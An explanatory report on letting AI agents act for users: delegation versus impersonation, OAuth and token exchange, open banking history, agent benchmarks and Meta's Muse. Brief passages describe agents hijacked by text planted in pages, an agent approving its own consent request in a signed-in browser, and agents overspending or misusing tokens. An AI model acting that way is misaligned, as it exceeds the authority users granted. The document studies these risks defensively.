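# Letting AI agents act for users across online services and protocols

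## What it means for an AI agent to act for a user

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and take steps towards a goal. A person sets the goal in ordinary language, and the agent decides which pages to open, which offers to compare, what to type into forms and when to pay. People have begun to ask agents to book travel, cancel subscriptions, file claims and trade, mostly on websites and systems that neither they nor the agents' makers control.

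Four parties take part when an agent acts for a user. The user is the person for whom the agent acts and whose authority it uses. The agent provider is the company that runs the agent, and it often supplies the model, memory and browser too. The service is the website, application or protocol on which the agent acts, and its operator. The fourth party is the agent, which has no legal standing. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out that existing institutions can deal with an agent more easily if they can connect its actions to a human or a corporation. They also distinguish the underlying model from an agent instance, which is one running copy with its own user, tools, memory and history. Two instances of the same model can work for different people and behave differently, so a service may have reason to treat them differently.

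In the example used throughout, an airline cancels a traveller's flight, and the traveller asks an agent to rebook the flight and the hotel for at most €200 extra in total. The request leaves much unspecified, such as whether an airline voucher counts towards the budget and whether a six-hour layover is acceptable. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for online identity, identifies this need for interpretation as the main difference from older software. A click on a "confirm" button is a clear, checkable statement of what the person wants, whereas an agent has to infer from loose instructions both what the user wants and how much authority the user meant to give.

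### Three routes to a service

An agent that works in a browser loads the airline's pages, reads them, and clicks and types as a person would. This approach is attractive because it needs no cooperation from the airline. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and established businesses, notes that some agents run in cloud browsers and can sign their requests, while others work inside the user's own browser or phone. When an agent works in the user's own browser or phone, the airline may receive the same cookies, account identity and device signals that it would receive from the user.

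The agent can also call an application programming interface (API), which is a set of requests that a service accepts from other software. It sends the booking reference and the chosen flight in a fixed format and gets back a price, a confirmation or an error. This works only if the airline has built the interface and opened it to outsiders. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, gives AI models a common way to connect to such tools and data.

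The agent can also talk to the service's own agent. It writes to the airline's chat assistant, explains the cancellation and asks what is available, and the two may negotiate the terms. Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A) sets rules for these structured exchanges. Because both sides are interpreting language, misunderstandings about what they agreed are more likely.

A single errand can use all of these. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that browses for holiday recommendations, searches for flights through APIs and messages an airline's agent to arrange the booking. In the rebooking case, the airline may well have an API, while a small hotel may have only a web page.

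### Who is asking, and what they may do

*AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards for agents, distinguishes authentication, which establishes who someone is, from authorisation, which determines what they may do. When a person logs in, a service can usually treat the two as one step, because the account holder may do whatever the account allows. With an agent, the service has to treat them separately. According to the OpenID Foundation white paper by South and colleagues, it has to authenticate both the agent software and the user, and confirm that the user intends to hand over specific permissions. Only then can it decide whether this agent may take this action for this person now. The airline might be certain of the traveller's identity and the agent's, and still not know whether the traveller agreed to pay €140 for a new seat.

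*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that even when a service knows exactly which agent it is dealing with, a genuine permission can still be misused because it covers too much or because its context gets lost between steps.

It also matters whether an agent impersonates the user or acts by delegation. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, RFC 8693, January 2020) gives the standard definitions of both. When A impersonates B, A has B's rights within some context and is indistinguishable from B there. When B delegates to A, A keeps a separate identity, and everyone understands that A is acting as B's representative. An agent that logs in with a traveller's airline password appears to the airline to be the traveller. If the traveller instead approves a permission that names the agent, the airline can tell that an agent is acting for the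 traveller.

Whether a service can see that an agent is acting is a separate matter from how much the agent may do. Jones and colleagues allow for an impersonating credential that is narrow, short-lived or single-use, while *Overlaying Governance* (2026), which proposes a framework for agent permissions, equates unconstrained delegation with classical impersonation. For ordinary users, though, visibility and limits mostly go together. A shared password hides the agent and opens the whole account, whereas a delegated permission identifies the agent and lists what it may do. Under the definition that *Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes, the agent may do only what the user's account already allows and the user has authorised, so the traveller cannot give the agent a refund right that the ticket lacks.

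When an agent impersonates a user, services often log its actions exactly as they would log the user's own. If something goes wrong, nobody can tell from such a record whether the user or the agent took the action.

### The cancelled flight, step by step

The rebooking looks like one request. It breaks down into a series of decisions, and they fall to different parties.

| Step | Traveller | Agent | Agent provider | Airline and hotel |
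|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | What the €200 covers; which arrival times will do | What the words leave open, and whether to ask | Which tasks its agents may take on | Nothing yet |
| Access | Which accounts to open to the agent, and for how long | Which permissions the task needs | Where to keep passwords or tokens | Whether to admit an agent, and on what proof |
| Search | Nothing, unless the agent asks | Which offers are current, and which flight fits which hotel night | Which sources the agent may use | Whether the searcher is a customer, and which fares to show |
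| Commitment | Whether to approve a choice that strains the instruction | Whether flight and hotel together stay under €200, and which to book first | When to force a pause for approval | Who is asking, for whom, and whether the permission covers this change at this price |
| Afterwards | Whether the result matches the request; whether to withdraw access | What to report back | Which records to keep, and for how long | Whether to issue a receipt; whether and how to reverse the change |

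Problems can arise at the commitment step. Suppose the new flight costs €140 extra and the hotel charges €75 to move the reservation. Each charge is under the €200 limit, but together they come to €215. Each business sees only its own charge, so neither can tell that the agent is about to break its instruction. Only the agent, its provider or a payment method with a shared cap could detect this. The order also matters, because an agent that changes the flight before discovering the hotel's fee has already spent most of the budget, perhaps irreversibly.

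Loosemore recommends that a service run three checks on every consequential request. It verifies the signature of whoever operates the agent, confirms that the user's permission covers this exact action and has not expired, and applies its own limits, asking the person for fresh confirmation before anything unusual or irreversible. If all three pass, the service acts and sends the person a receipt. These checks work even when an attacker has hijacked the agent, but in the €215 case both the airline and the hotel could run them correctly and still approve. Loosemore also acknowledges that many agents may present no evidence, in which case the service cannot run the first two checks and relies on limits, confirmation and redress. On this view, a valid login is evidence that someone controls the account but does not prove that a human performed the action.

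### Password sharing, OAuth and open banking

Software acted for people on other companies' websites long before language models. Account aggregators appeared in the United States in 1999 and 2000. A customer gave the aggregator the usernames and PINs for several bank, card and brokerage accounts. The aggregator stored them, logged in to each site as the customer, copied the balances and displayed them together. This copying, known as screen scraping, usually involved no contract with the bank. *Financial Account Aggregation* (Spiotto, 2002), a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago paper, cites estimates of 10,000 users at the start of 2000 and between 300,000 and a million two years later. Banks disliked aggregation at first. First Union sued the bill-management company PayTrust in December 1999 to stop it scraping the bank's site, but not much later Wells Fargo teamed up with the aggregation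 firm Yodlee to offer the service itself, according to Bank Director's *The Aggregation Bandwagon*.

US regulators described the impersonation problem as early as 2001, when the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Bank-Provided Account Aggregation Services*. The guidance warned that a website might be unable to tell a customer from an aggregator when both used the same password, and that this weakened its access controls and records. It suggested that aggregators authenticate themselves separately and encouraged direct data feeds instead of scraping. It also anticipated a dispute that has returned with AI agents, warning that an aggregator might be liable for a transaction if it could not prove the customer had ordered it.

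Password sharing did less harm than feared, at least in those years. Spiotto found no significant losses clearly tied to aggregation, and reported that by 2002 banks could generally tell an aggregator's visits from a customer's. This is only slightly reassuring about agents that impersonate users, because the early aggregators mainly read balances, while an agent with the traveller's login can spend money.

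By 2007 many sites were asking new members for their email password to import their address book. Messina (2007), in *Announcing OAuth 1.0 Public Draft 1*, called this a really bad idea, partly because users could withdraw access only by changing the password, which cut off every other site that had it. The photo site Flickr was already issuing each outside application a separate token, which the user could limit or revoke. Web developers turned that practice into an open standard, OAuth. Messina compared it to a valet key, which lets an attendant park the car without opening the trunk, and wrote of a "web agent" that could check someone's mail without being able to pretend to be them.

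*The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012; RFC 6749) describes how a user can give one service limited access to their data on another. In rough outline, when a user wants a printing company to print photos stored on another site, the company sends them to a login server that the photo site trusts. The user signs in there and approves the request, and the server issues the company an access token, a digital pass that the photo site accepts in place of a password. The token has a lifetime and a scope, which lists the actions or data it permits. The printing company never sees the password, so a break-in there does not expose it.

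This is a working form of delegation, and most proposals for agents build on it, but it doesn't fit agents perfectly. A printing company does one predictable thing, so a scope such as "read photos" describes its job well. But a scope such as "change bookings" does not include a €200 limit, although later extensions to OAuth can add one. *AI Identity* argues that developers who apply OAuth 2.0 to agents unmodified end up either replaying the user's own token, which is impersonation again, or handing out overly broad keys.

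In banking, the European Union's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), of 2015, gave licensed outside firms access to payment accounts with the customer's consent. A European Commission statement reproduced by API Evangelist (2017) limited those firms to data the customer had explicitly authorised and said that screen scraping would no longer be allowed. Whether PSD2 banned scraping was disputed, but on either reading software could no longer pass itself off as the customer. Pinsent Masons' *Screen scraping to be prohibited under PSD2* quotes the head of the European Banking Authority, Andrea Enria, who described the forbidden practice as access "without identification". Financial IT's *PSD2 Myth Debunking* likewise cites Article 66, which requires a firm that initiates payments to identify itself to the bank every time, and on this reading a firm that has done so could still scrape.

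Britain's open banking scheme launched on 13 January 2018 under an order from the competition authority, according to TechRepublic's *UK Open Banking Celebrates 8th Anniversary With 16M Users* (2026). Open Banking Limited, the company behind the scheme, reported in July 2026 that the nine largest banks had handled more than a billion payments and 100 billion API calls since the launch. June's total was about 40 million payments, including about 7.7 million recurring payments between a customer's own accounts. For these, the customer sets limits once and the software then pays without further approval, which is close to what the traveller wants from the agent. The terms of access remain unsettled in the United States, where PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (2026) reported in August that the consumer finance regulator was moving to let banks charge outside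 firms for data.

So delegation to software can work at national scale. But it did so for a short list of actions among authorised firms, and banks were legally ordered to take part, whereas the airline and the hotel are not.

### Infrastructure outside the agent

Chan and colleagues propose the term agent infrastructure for technical systems and shared protocols, external to agents, that shape how agents interact with and affect their surroundings. They compare training a model to follow instructions to driver education, and agent infrastructure to traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras. Their paper catalogues proposals and open questions without testing them, but its division of infrastructure into three functions remains in use.

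Attribution connects actions and properties to particular agents, users or companies. Its main tool is identity binding, which ties an agent to a legal identity much as a licence plate ties a car to its owner. A trusted intermediary could hold the traveller's name and release it only when needed, so the airline would not have to learn it. Attribution also uses IDs for agent instances and certificates for claims about them, such as which tools an agent can use. These certificates can be misleading. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them; one study found the certified sites less trustworthy than the rest. Identity binding also does not limit an agent's behaviour. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes it, as the way to establish who acts for whom, from delegation, which limits the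 authority passed on.

Shaping interactions covers how agents deal with services and with one another. It includes separate channels for agent traffic, communication protocols, mechanisms such as escrow that make promises binding, and oversight layers. An oversight layer detects when someone should step in and lets them do so. In the traveller's case, this would be the pause at €215.

The remaining function is to detect harmful actions and remedy them, through incident reports and through rollbacks that void or undo what an agent did. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which takes up the same three functions, judges this infrastructure to be the less mature part, even though a rollback helps when few have adopted the mechanism, whereas an agent ID is useful only if other parties recognise it. One reason, Chan and colleagues suggest, is that a merchant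 will find it hard to forecast demand if orders may be undone at unpredictable rates. A hotel that has resold the traveller's old room also has little incentive to reverse the change. Easy rollbacks could also make users and developers careless, since somebody else would bear the consequences of their mistakes.

None of this determines who is liable when an agent makes a mistake, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. They also worry that the wrong system could be adopted too widely. The protocol that directs traffic between the internet's networks lets any network claim to have a route to any other, and in 2008 a Pakistani internet provider trying to block YouTube within Pakistan took it down worldwide. Networks have since been slow to adopt a version that can verify such claims.

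## What agents can complete for users, and how reliably

Infrastructure of this kind is worth building only if agents can finish the tasks people give them. Researchers measure this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed method of judging success. The best agents now score above the human baseline on short computer tasks. But they leave around half of the tasks unfinished, and often more, when the tasks would take a person an hour or longer, or are open-ended requests that need live websites.

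### From two-minute tasks to two-hour ones

OSWorld-Verified is a set of 369 tasks on a Linux desktop, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a setting. A program checks the state of the computer afterwards. The human baseline is 72.4%, according to gentic.news. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the maintainers' results, put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% on 7 August and Intelligence-Indeed Agent at 90.2%. *cua-speedrun* (2026) notes that several other developers also report above-human scores.

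A typical task of this sort takes a person only about two minutes. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) therefore uses 108 longer tasks, which take people a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent must file an expense claim by reading the policy, matching emailed receipts to bank charges, and recovering personal details from an old report, then revise the claim when a new email arrives halfway through. Two people worked through each task to check that it was solvable, so the human baseline is completion time rather than success rate.

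Scoring relies mostly on programs that test the final state against an average of 27 checkpoints per task. The partial score gives credit for each checkpoint, while full completion requires all of them. In June 2026 the best agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, had a partial score of 54.8% but fully completed only 20.6% of the tasks, at about $72 each. Steel.dev, which tracks published results, lists these among the later runs:

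| System | Partial score | Fully completed | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 31.4% | Snorkel AI, a co-author of the benchmark |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | 32.0% | Meta, in its own set-up |
| Simular Sai | 73.0% | 28.3% | Simular, also a co-author |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | none given | OpenAI, on the tasks that work without internet access |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |

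Excluding Anthropic's modified run, the share of tasks fully completed rose from about a fifth to about a third within a few months. An August release of the benchmark changed some tasks and grading, so part of that rise may not be real progress. Agents also became faster. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports roughly 40 minutes per task in simulations, compared with 75 for the company's previous model.

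The partial score is a poor guide for someone delegating an errand, because an agent that changed the traveller's flight but left the hotel unbooked might still pass most of the checkpoints. Simular's system has a higher partial score than Claude Opus 5 but finishes fewer tasks.

In the June runs, agents completed a much smaller share of long tasks than short ones. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of the tasks that take a person under 45 minutes. No model exceeded 10% on tasks that take 137 to 163 minutes, and every model plotted scored zero on longer ones. The agents could click and type well enough, but XLANG Lab found that they dropped constraints, missed information that arrived midway, guessed instead of asking the user, and skipped checks. An agent that let the traveller's flight and hotel charges reach €215 would be dropping a constraint. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as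 better at asking when the answer could change the outcome, which would help with the guessing.

### Live websites

*OSWorld 2.0* uses copies of websites, which change only when the researchers change them. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the live web with 77 everyday requests, such as finding a bag under $75 that suits a full day's backpacking. Many bags could be right, so the researchers set criteria in advance instead of a single correct answer. Programs check things like arithmetic and price caps. An AI judge compares the agent's claims with the pages it cites, then scores each part of the result from 1 to 5. To pass, a result needs at least 85% overall and no part below 3.

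Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 shared first place on the leaderboard in November 2026, each passing 54.55% of the tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each passed 49.35%. The best pass rate was 48% for comparing options and 67% for planning. The leaderboard has no human entry, and people don't fully agree on what counts as a good result. Agreement between two human graders was 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the AI judge's agreement with them was about the same (0.63).

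The failures are often subtle. One user planned to buy a cabin near Asheville, North Carolina, as a short-term rental and asked for a check of the market. GPT-6 Sol noted that the property must be legally eligible but didn't look up whether local rules allow such rentals, which the plan depends on. In another task, GPT-6.1 Sol found an important caveat about some wage figures but left it out of the table it delivered. The strongest agents most often lost points for making claims that the pages they cited didn't fully support.

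An agent's success rate depends on the software that runs it and its effort setting, as well as on the model. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 32% of the tasks inside OpenAI's Codex software and 13% inside Qwen Code, a rival program. GPT-6 Sol passed 30% at its lowest effort setting and 45% at its highest, for about five times the cost. Answers also go out of date. When Huang and colleagues rescored one fixed set of answers against the live web, the average score fell from 69% to 61% in 30 days, as prices and listings changed.

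These are mostly research and planning tasks in which the agent doesn't buy anything. REAL, a set of 112 tasks on replicas of popular websites, does include actions such as ordering food or booking a stay, and a program checks the final state of the site. Odysseys has 200 long browsing tasks on live sites, which a judge scores against a list of requirements. According to *PersonaCUABench* (October 2026), the best agents complete fewer than half of the tasks in either set.

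Agents score higher on other live-web tests. In Browser Use's *Claude Fable Sets High Score on BU Bench*, Claude Fable 5 completed 80% of 100 tasks at an average cost of $5.81 per task, though this was the company's own test, run with its own software. On Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 real sites and an AI judge, *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026) reports 52.4% for a team of agents running on a fairly small model, Qwen3.6-27B. The tests' tasks and judges differ too much to compare these scores. The scores are also already becoming outdated. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, announces further gains in computer use, and neither Steel.dev's list nor the *EverydayBench* leaderboard includes those models.

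### Success once and success every time

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and errors are independent and uncorrected, its chance of completing a 20-step errand without a mistake is 0.99^20, or about 82%. Over 100 steps, the chance falls to 37%. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 steps on *OSWorld 2.0* when it took one action at a time. At 99% per step, the chance of completing that many steps without a mistake would be about 4%. To finish 95% of 20-step errands, an agent would have to get each step right about 99.74% of the time.

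Opus 4.7 completed 13.9% of those long tasks, which corresponds to about 99.4% per step. The per-step figure is rough because real agents break both assumptions. They can correct their own mistakes. For example, an agent that picks the wrong date may notice and go back. If it catches half of its errors, success over 20 steps rises from 82% to about 90%. Agents did little of this in the June runs, where XLANG Lab found that they spent less than 7% of their effort on recovery and repair.

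Errors also cluster. An agent that wrongly assumes the airline voucher doesn't count towards the €200 will carry that mistake through every later step, even if it performs each of those steps perfectly. Clustering puts many errors in some runs, but for the same average error rate it leaves more runs with none. The harm an error does depends on the step, since a wrong click on a search page wastes seconds but one on "confirm" may cost the user the fare.

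A benchmark score usually estimates success on one attempt. Someone who delegates the same kind of errand every month needs the agent to succeed every time. Researchers often write the rate of success on all of k attempts as pass^k. The top *EverydayBench* score of 54.55% (42 of 77 tasks) is compatible with different rates of repeated success. Pass^3 would be 16% if every task had the same independent chance of passing on each run, but 55% if the same 42 tasks passed every time.

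Some evidence suggests that success depends more on the task than on luck, though it comes from a different kind of work, reverse-engineering software. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in one test in a single attempt and 68.7% within four. If attempts were independent and had equal chances of success, the second figure would have been about 96%. So the model kept failing many of the same tasks, and it probably kept solving many of the same ones too. This consistency offers users little reassurance because they generally don't know in advance which errands an agent will keep failing.

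Published scores are little help to users who want to know how reliably an agent will complete a task. Claude Fable 5's 86.0% on OSWorld-Verified comes from one run. According to Steel.dev, Anthropic averaged five runs for Claude Opus 5 on *OSWorld 2.0*, while Google took the best of three for Gemini 4 Argon. Huang and colleagues restarted any run interrupted by a timeout or crash until one finished cleanly. Restarting is reasonable for comparing models, but a traveller whose agent crashes after paying for the flight can't restart from the beginning.

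### Muse, a deployed agent

Meta launched Muse, an agent for consumers, on 8 September 2026. PPC Land reports that it was available only in the United States at first, through phone apps, the web and WhatsApp, and that most uses are free. People can ask it to send an email, book travel or negotiate a lower bill, or give it a long-term goal to work on in the background. The 32.0% result for Muse Spark 1.3 gives a rough idea of how well Muse handles long tasks, although Meta did not say at launch which model version Muse runs on.

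Each user's agent has its own virtual machine, a simulated computer in Meta's cloud with a browser and file storage. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026), written by a Meta vice-president, describes how the company split this machine in two. The agent works inside a sealed compartment, where it reads web pages and emails that might be hostile. Passwords and payment details stay outside, and the agent can use them without seeing them. A program called Sentinel, also outside the compartment, must approve anything the agent does before it reaches the internet, and decides when to ask the user.

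Meta built the system assuming that the agent may be under attack. Sheasha expects it to keep making mistakes, but fewer and less damaging ones. The company offers up to $130,000 to anyone who shows that text planted in a page or message can take over one user's agent.

PPC Land reports that Juozas Kaziukėnas, an entrepreneur who inspected Muse's code, found three ways it can check out. Muse can type card details into a shop's ordinary web form, exchange structured data with shops on Shopify, or use Stripe's Link service on sites that already work with Stripe. In all three cases, the user first has to choose Allow or Deny. Link generates a new card number for each transaction, so the shop never holds the user's real one. This protects against theft of the number but not against an agent buying the wrong ticket, which the user has to catch when approving the purchase.

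Muse asks for approval before it sends mail, makes a purchase or does something else that is hard to undo, but it browses without asking. Meta's designers feared that people who see a prompt at every step would learn to approve everything. Users can also limit its access in advance, for instance by letting it read email but not send any. A traveller who approved a flight and a hotel separately would still have to add up the two charges.

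### What people hand over

Actual use seems to lag well behind what agents can do. Loosemore cites a 4,700% rise in visits to US shops from links in AI services in the year to July 2025, from a tiny base. Most of these visitors were people using AI to research a purchase, and they were less likely to buy than other visitors. In public services, objections to property-tax valuations in one Dutch municipality rose by 400% after a company launched an AI platform for filing them. But the published cases of this sort involve people, their representatives and campaigns using AI, not agents working through a service by themselves.

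Agent providers hold most of the information about how often users step in to correct an agent and which errands they choose not to delegate. A shop or a town hall can count visits and objections, but it can't see either of these. Meta gives one small clue in its account of early tests, reporting that Muse could do so many things that people did not know where to start, so the designers added a tab that suggests tasks.

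### What holds delegation back

Agents are already useful for looking things up and comparing products if the user checks the result. Errands that spend money or change a booking are harder to delegate, and reliability is probably the main obstacle. If an agent fully completes only a third of long tasks, the user has to supervise all of them, because they can't tell in advance which ones will succeed, and this uses up much of the time that delegating was meant to save.

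Blocked access hardly affects the benchmark scores, because researchers design their tests to avoid it. XLANG Lab hosted its own copies of websites partly to avoid anti-bot blocks, and *PersonaCUABench* left out sites that block automated access, which real users can't do. Kaziukėnas expects most website operators to block agents that browse their pages, and Amazon has blocked Muse. A better model would not complete the traveller's errand on a site that blocks the agent.

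Users' willingness is the hardest of these limits to judge. Shoppers who research with AI and then don't buy may not trust agents with their money, may have used an agent that couldn't finish the purchase, or may only have wanted to compare prices. Muse could help separate these explanations because it asks for approval at the moment of payment, so Meta could count how often users choose Deny.

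## How a user grants limited authority

An unreliable agent can do less harm if it has only the authority its task requires. OAuth's scoped tokens are the usual way to set these limits. The July 2026 version of MCP also builds on OAuth, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*. But OAuth was designed for more predictable software, and engineers disagree about whether to extend it for agents or design a replacement.

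### One grant from request to revocation

Suppose the airline has an API and its own login server. Some time ago, a developer at the agent provider registered the agent with the airline and received a client identifier for it. When the traveller asks for the rebooking, the grant goes like this:

1. The agent provider sends the traveller's browser to the airline's login server. The request contains the client identifier, the scopes the agent wants, such as "read bookings" and "change bookings", and the address to return to.
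2. The traveller signs in and sees a consent page that names the agent and lists the permissions, then approves or refuses.
3. The login server sends the browser back with a single-use code. The provider's server swaps the code for an access token, which therefore never passes through the browser.
4. The agent attaches the token to each request it makes to the airline's API. The API checks that the token is genuine and unexpired, and that its scope covers the action.
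5. The token expires, for instance after an hour. The provider may also hold a refresh token, which it can trade for a new access token without involving the traveller.
6. If the traveller has second thoughts, they remove the agent in their account settings, and the login server stops accepting the refresh token.

Revocation may not take effect at once. An API that checks every token with the login server will detect the revocation immediately, but one that checks only the signature and expiry date will keep accepting the access token until it expires.

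The consent page protects the traveller only if the traveller personally approves the request. An agent that controls a browser where the traveller is already signed in could approve its own request.

Most access tokens are bearer tokens, so anyone who obtains one can use it. Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, compares them to cash. An extension called DPoP (RFC 9449) ties the token to a cryptographic key that the software holds, so a thief would need the key as well. DPoP does not stop an agent from misusing a token it legitimately holds.

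### What OAuth takes for granted

In the example, the developer knew in advance that the agent would deal with this airline. Hardt (2026), who edited the OAuth 2.0 standard, argues in *AAuth Protocol* that agents instead find services as they go. A client identifier works only at the server that issued it, so GitHub won't accept one from Google. If the traveller's hotel can't move the reservation and the agent finds a room at an unfamiliar guesthouse, it has no identifier there and no developer on hand to register it. Everyone who uses the same agent also shares its identifier, so the identifier doesn't distinguish one running copy from another.

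A consent page also works only when someone is there to read it. A refresh token lets an agent work through the night, but only with permissions that the user has already approved. If the agent discovers at 3 a.m. that it must cancel one room before booking another, and it doesn't have permission to cancel, it has to wait or wake the traveller. The OpenID Foundation has a standard for sending approval requests to a phone, which helps if the user answers. Asking for every conceivable permission at the start would avoid the delay, but it would remove the limits that were the reason for using OAuth.

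Each token works only at services that trust its issuer. The airline's token doesn't work at the hotel, so the traveller goes through two consent pages, and neither login server has a record of the other grant. Agents that use many tools need more of these separate grants. The Agentic AI Foundation describes a typical MCP deployment as having several possible tool servers and login servers, with more services behind them.

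Long tasks create other problems. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* points out that a sub-agent doing part of the job can continue after the main agent changes its plan. A queued message can still be sent after the user has withdrawn approval for it, and an agent that never received confirmation of a successful operation may repeat it. The survey also notes that the plan is often incomplete when the user grants authority. Two approaches to the same goal may need different permissions, and when the user sees the consent page, nobody knows which approach the agent will take.

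### Naming both the user and the agent

The basic grant identifies the traveller and the registered application. Token exchange, which Jones and colleagues specify in RFC 8693, can also name the agent as a separate party. The agent provider sends the login server two tokens, one for the traveller and one for the agent. If the airline's policy allows it, the server returns a single token in which the field `sub` (for subject) names the traveller and `act` (for actor) names the agent. A request with only the traveller's token allows impersonation but not delegation. The traveller's token may also have a `may_act` field listing who is allowed to act for them, and the server can check the agent against it.

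Exchanges can follow one another. If the main agent gives the hotel part of the job to a sub-agent, the next token can name the sub-agent in `act`, with the main agent nested inside. The nesting records who passed authority to whom, which is useful after a mistake. But Jones and colleagues require services to consider only the current actor when deciding on access, and to treat earlier ones as information. A hotel that follows the standard can't refuse a request just because it distrusts an earlier agent.

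Software uses these fields inconsistently, according to *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, an April 2026 draft. The draft would give each field one meaning: `client_id` for the registered application, `sub` for the person whose authority the agent uses, and the `sub` inside `act` for whoever is using that authority.

### Stating a single transaction

*OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, RFC 9396, May 2023) defines a field called `authorization_details`, which holds a structured description of what the software may do, in more detail than a scope such as "change bookings" gives. Its running example is a payment of €123.50 to one merchant's account. The login server uses the description to ask the user for consent, and must reject a request that contains a type or field it doesn't recognise. The user can approve less than the software requested.

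Combined with token exchange, the traveller's permission for the flight could look like this (the names are invented):

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.airline.example",
  "aud": "https://api.airline.example",
  "sub": "traveller-4471",
  "act": {
    "iss": "https://agentprovider.example",
    "sub": "agent-82c1"
  },
  "client_id": "travel-assistant",
  "iat": 1796464800,
  "exp": 1796468400,
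  "authorization_details": [
    {
      "type": "https://airline.example/rebooking",
      "actions": ["search", "change_flight"],
      "locations": ["https://api.airline.example/bookings"],
      "identifier": "booking-K7QX2M",
      "max_extra_charge": { "currency": "EUR", "amount": "200.00" }
    }
  ]
}
```

The field `iss` identifies the login server that issued the token, and `aud` identifies the API that should accept it. The two long numbers are the times of issue and expiry, in seconds since 1970. They are an hour apart on 5 December 2026. The login server signs the whole token, so the agent can't raise the limit without invalidating the signature. The airline would have to define the type and the field `max_extra_charge`, because RFC 9396 supplies only a few general-purpose fields, such as `actions` and `identifier`.

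This token lets the airline refuse a €250 change, or any change to someone else's booking. The airline still can't prevent the €215 overspend, even if the hotel accepts a similar token with the same cap. The traveller could split the budget into €140 for the flight and €60 for the hotel, and the hotel would then refuse the €75. But it would also refuse an €80 fee after a €120 flight change, even though the two together fit the budget exactly. Some companies are building payment mandates partly to enforce a shared total.

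Software can also easily ask for too much by accident. Each entry in `authorization_details` requests every listed action on every listed type of data. Lodderstedt and colleagues give the example of an entry that lists the actions "read" and "write" and the data "contacts" and "photos". It grants all four combinations, including writing to the contacts. Software that only needs to read contacts and write photos should send two separate entries. Token exchange likewise applies every requested scope to every requested service.

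### From plain language to checkable rules

Few users will want to write formal permission rules themselves. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South and colleagues propose that a language model draft the rules and the user check them. In their example, a user writes that the agent may read and edit the folders about "projectAlpha" but may not open the financial ones. The model works out which folders this means and writes a policy in a formal permission language, which the user corrects and approves. Ordinary software then enforces the policy without needing a model to interpret it again.

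South and colleagues want firm limits to apply more to resources, such as files, accounts and APIs, than to tasks. Software can easily check that an agent touched only one booking, but it can't easily check that the agent chose a sensible flight. A limit on resources also holds when somebody has tricked the agent, because the software enforces it regardless of the agent's reasons.

Translating the user's instructions into permissions is the weak point. A model might turn "at most €200 extra in total" into €200 for each booking, and a traveller could well approve it because the figure looks right. South and colleagues leave the reliability of translation to future work, and their paper proposes a design but reports no experiment. They recognize that people tire of reviewing permissions, and suggest reserving individual approvals for unusual or risky actions.

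The same paper sets out three credentials. An ID token identifies the user, and is the kind people already use to log in to one site with an account from another. An agent-ID token describes the agent, including what it can't do. South and colleagues imagine a doctor's text-only agent that logs in to a patient portal and gives a diagnosis without watching a specialist's video. An agent-ID token listing the agent's text-only limitation would have let the portal ask for a human review. The delegation token connects the user to the agent. It contains the agent's permissions, references to the other two tokens, and an expiry time or an address where services can check whether the user has revoked it.

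In ordinary OAuth, the airline's login server issues and signs the token. Here, the user signs the delegation token, and any service that trusts the user's identity provider can check it. One grant could then work for both the airline and the hotel, if both can interpret its terms. Users would need signing keys, which their phones or identity providers would probably have to manage.

Verifiable credentials are another way to carry the same information. A verifiable credential is a digital statement signed by its issuer, such as an airline's statement that a person holds a valid ticket. Anyone with the issuer's public key can check it. The World Wide Web Consortium maintains the standard. Some versions let the holder reveal only part of a credential, so a traveller could prove to a hotel offering stranded passengers a discount that they have a ticket, without revealing their passport number.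 The airline need not learn where the traveller showed the credential.

That independence from the issuer also makes revocation harder. The signature on a credential remains valid after the airline cancels the ticket, so the hotel has to check the current status separately. OAuth and OpenID Connect, the related login standard, already have well-tested software for renewing and revoking tokens and for restricting them to one service. South and colleagues therefore favour using ordinary tokens for routine access and including verifiable credentials inside them when a service requires more evidence.

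### Passing authority to sub-agents

Agents often divide a job among sub-agents. The traveller's main agent might give the flight to one and the hotel to another, and each may call other tools. Under the chain rule, or attenuation, authority may shrink at each step but never grow. If A₀ is the set of actions the user has authorised, A₁ the set the main agent holds and A₂ the set its sub-agent holds, then A₂ ⊆ A₁ ⊆ A₀. Each element of these sets is an action on a particular resource under particular conditions, such as changing booking K7QX2M before noon.

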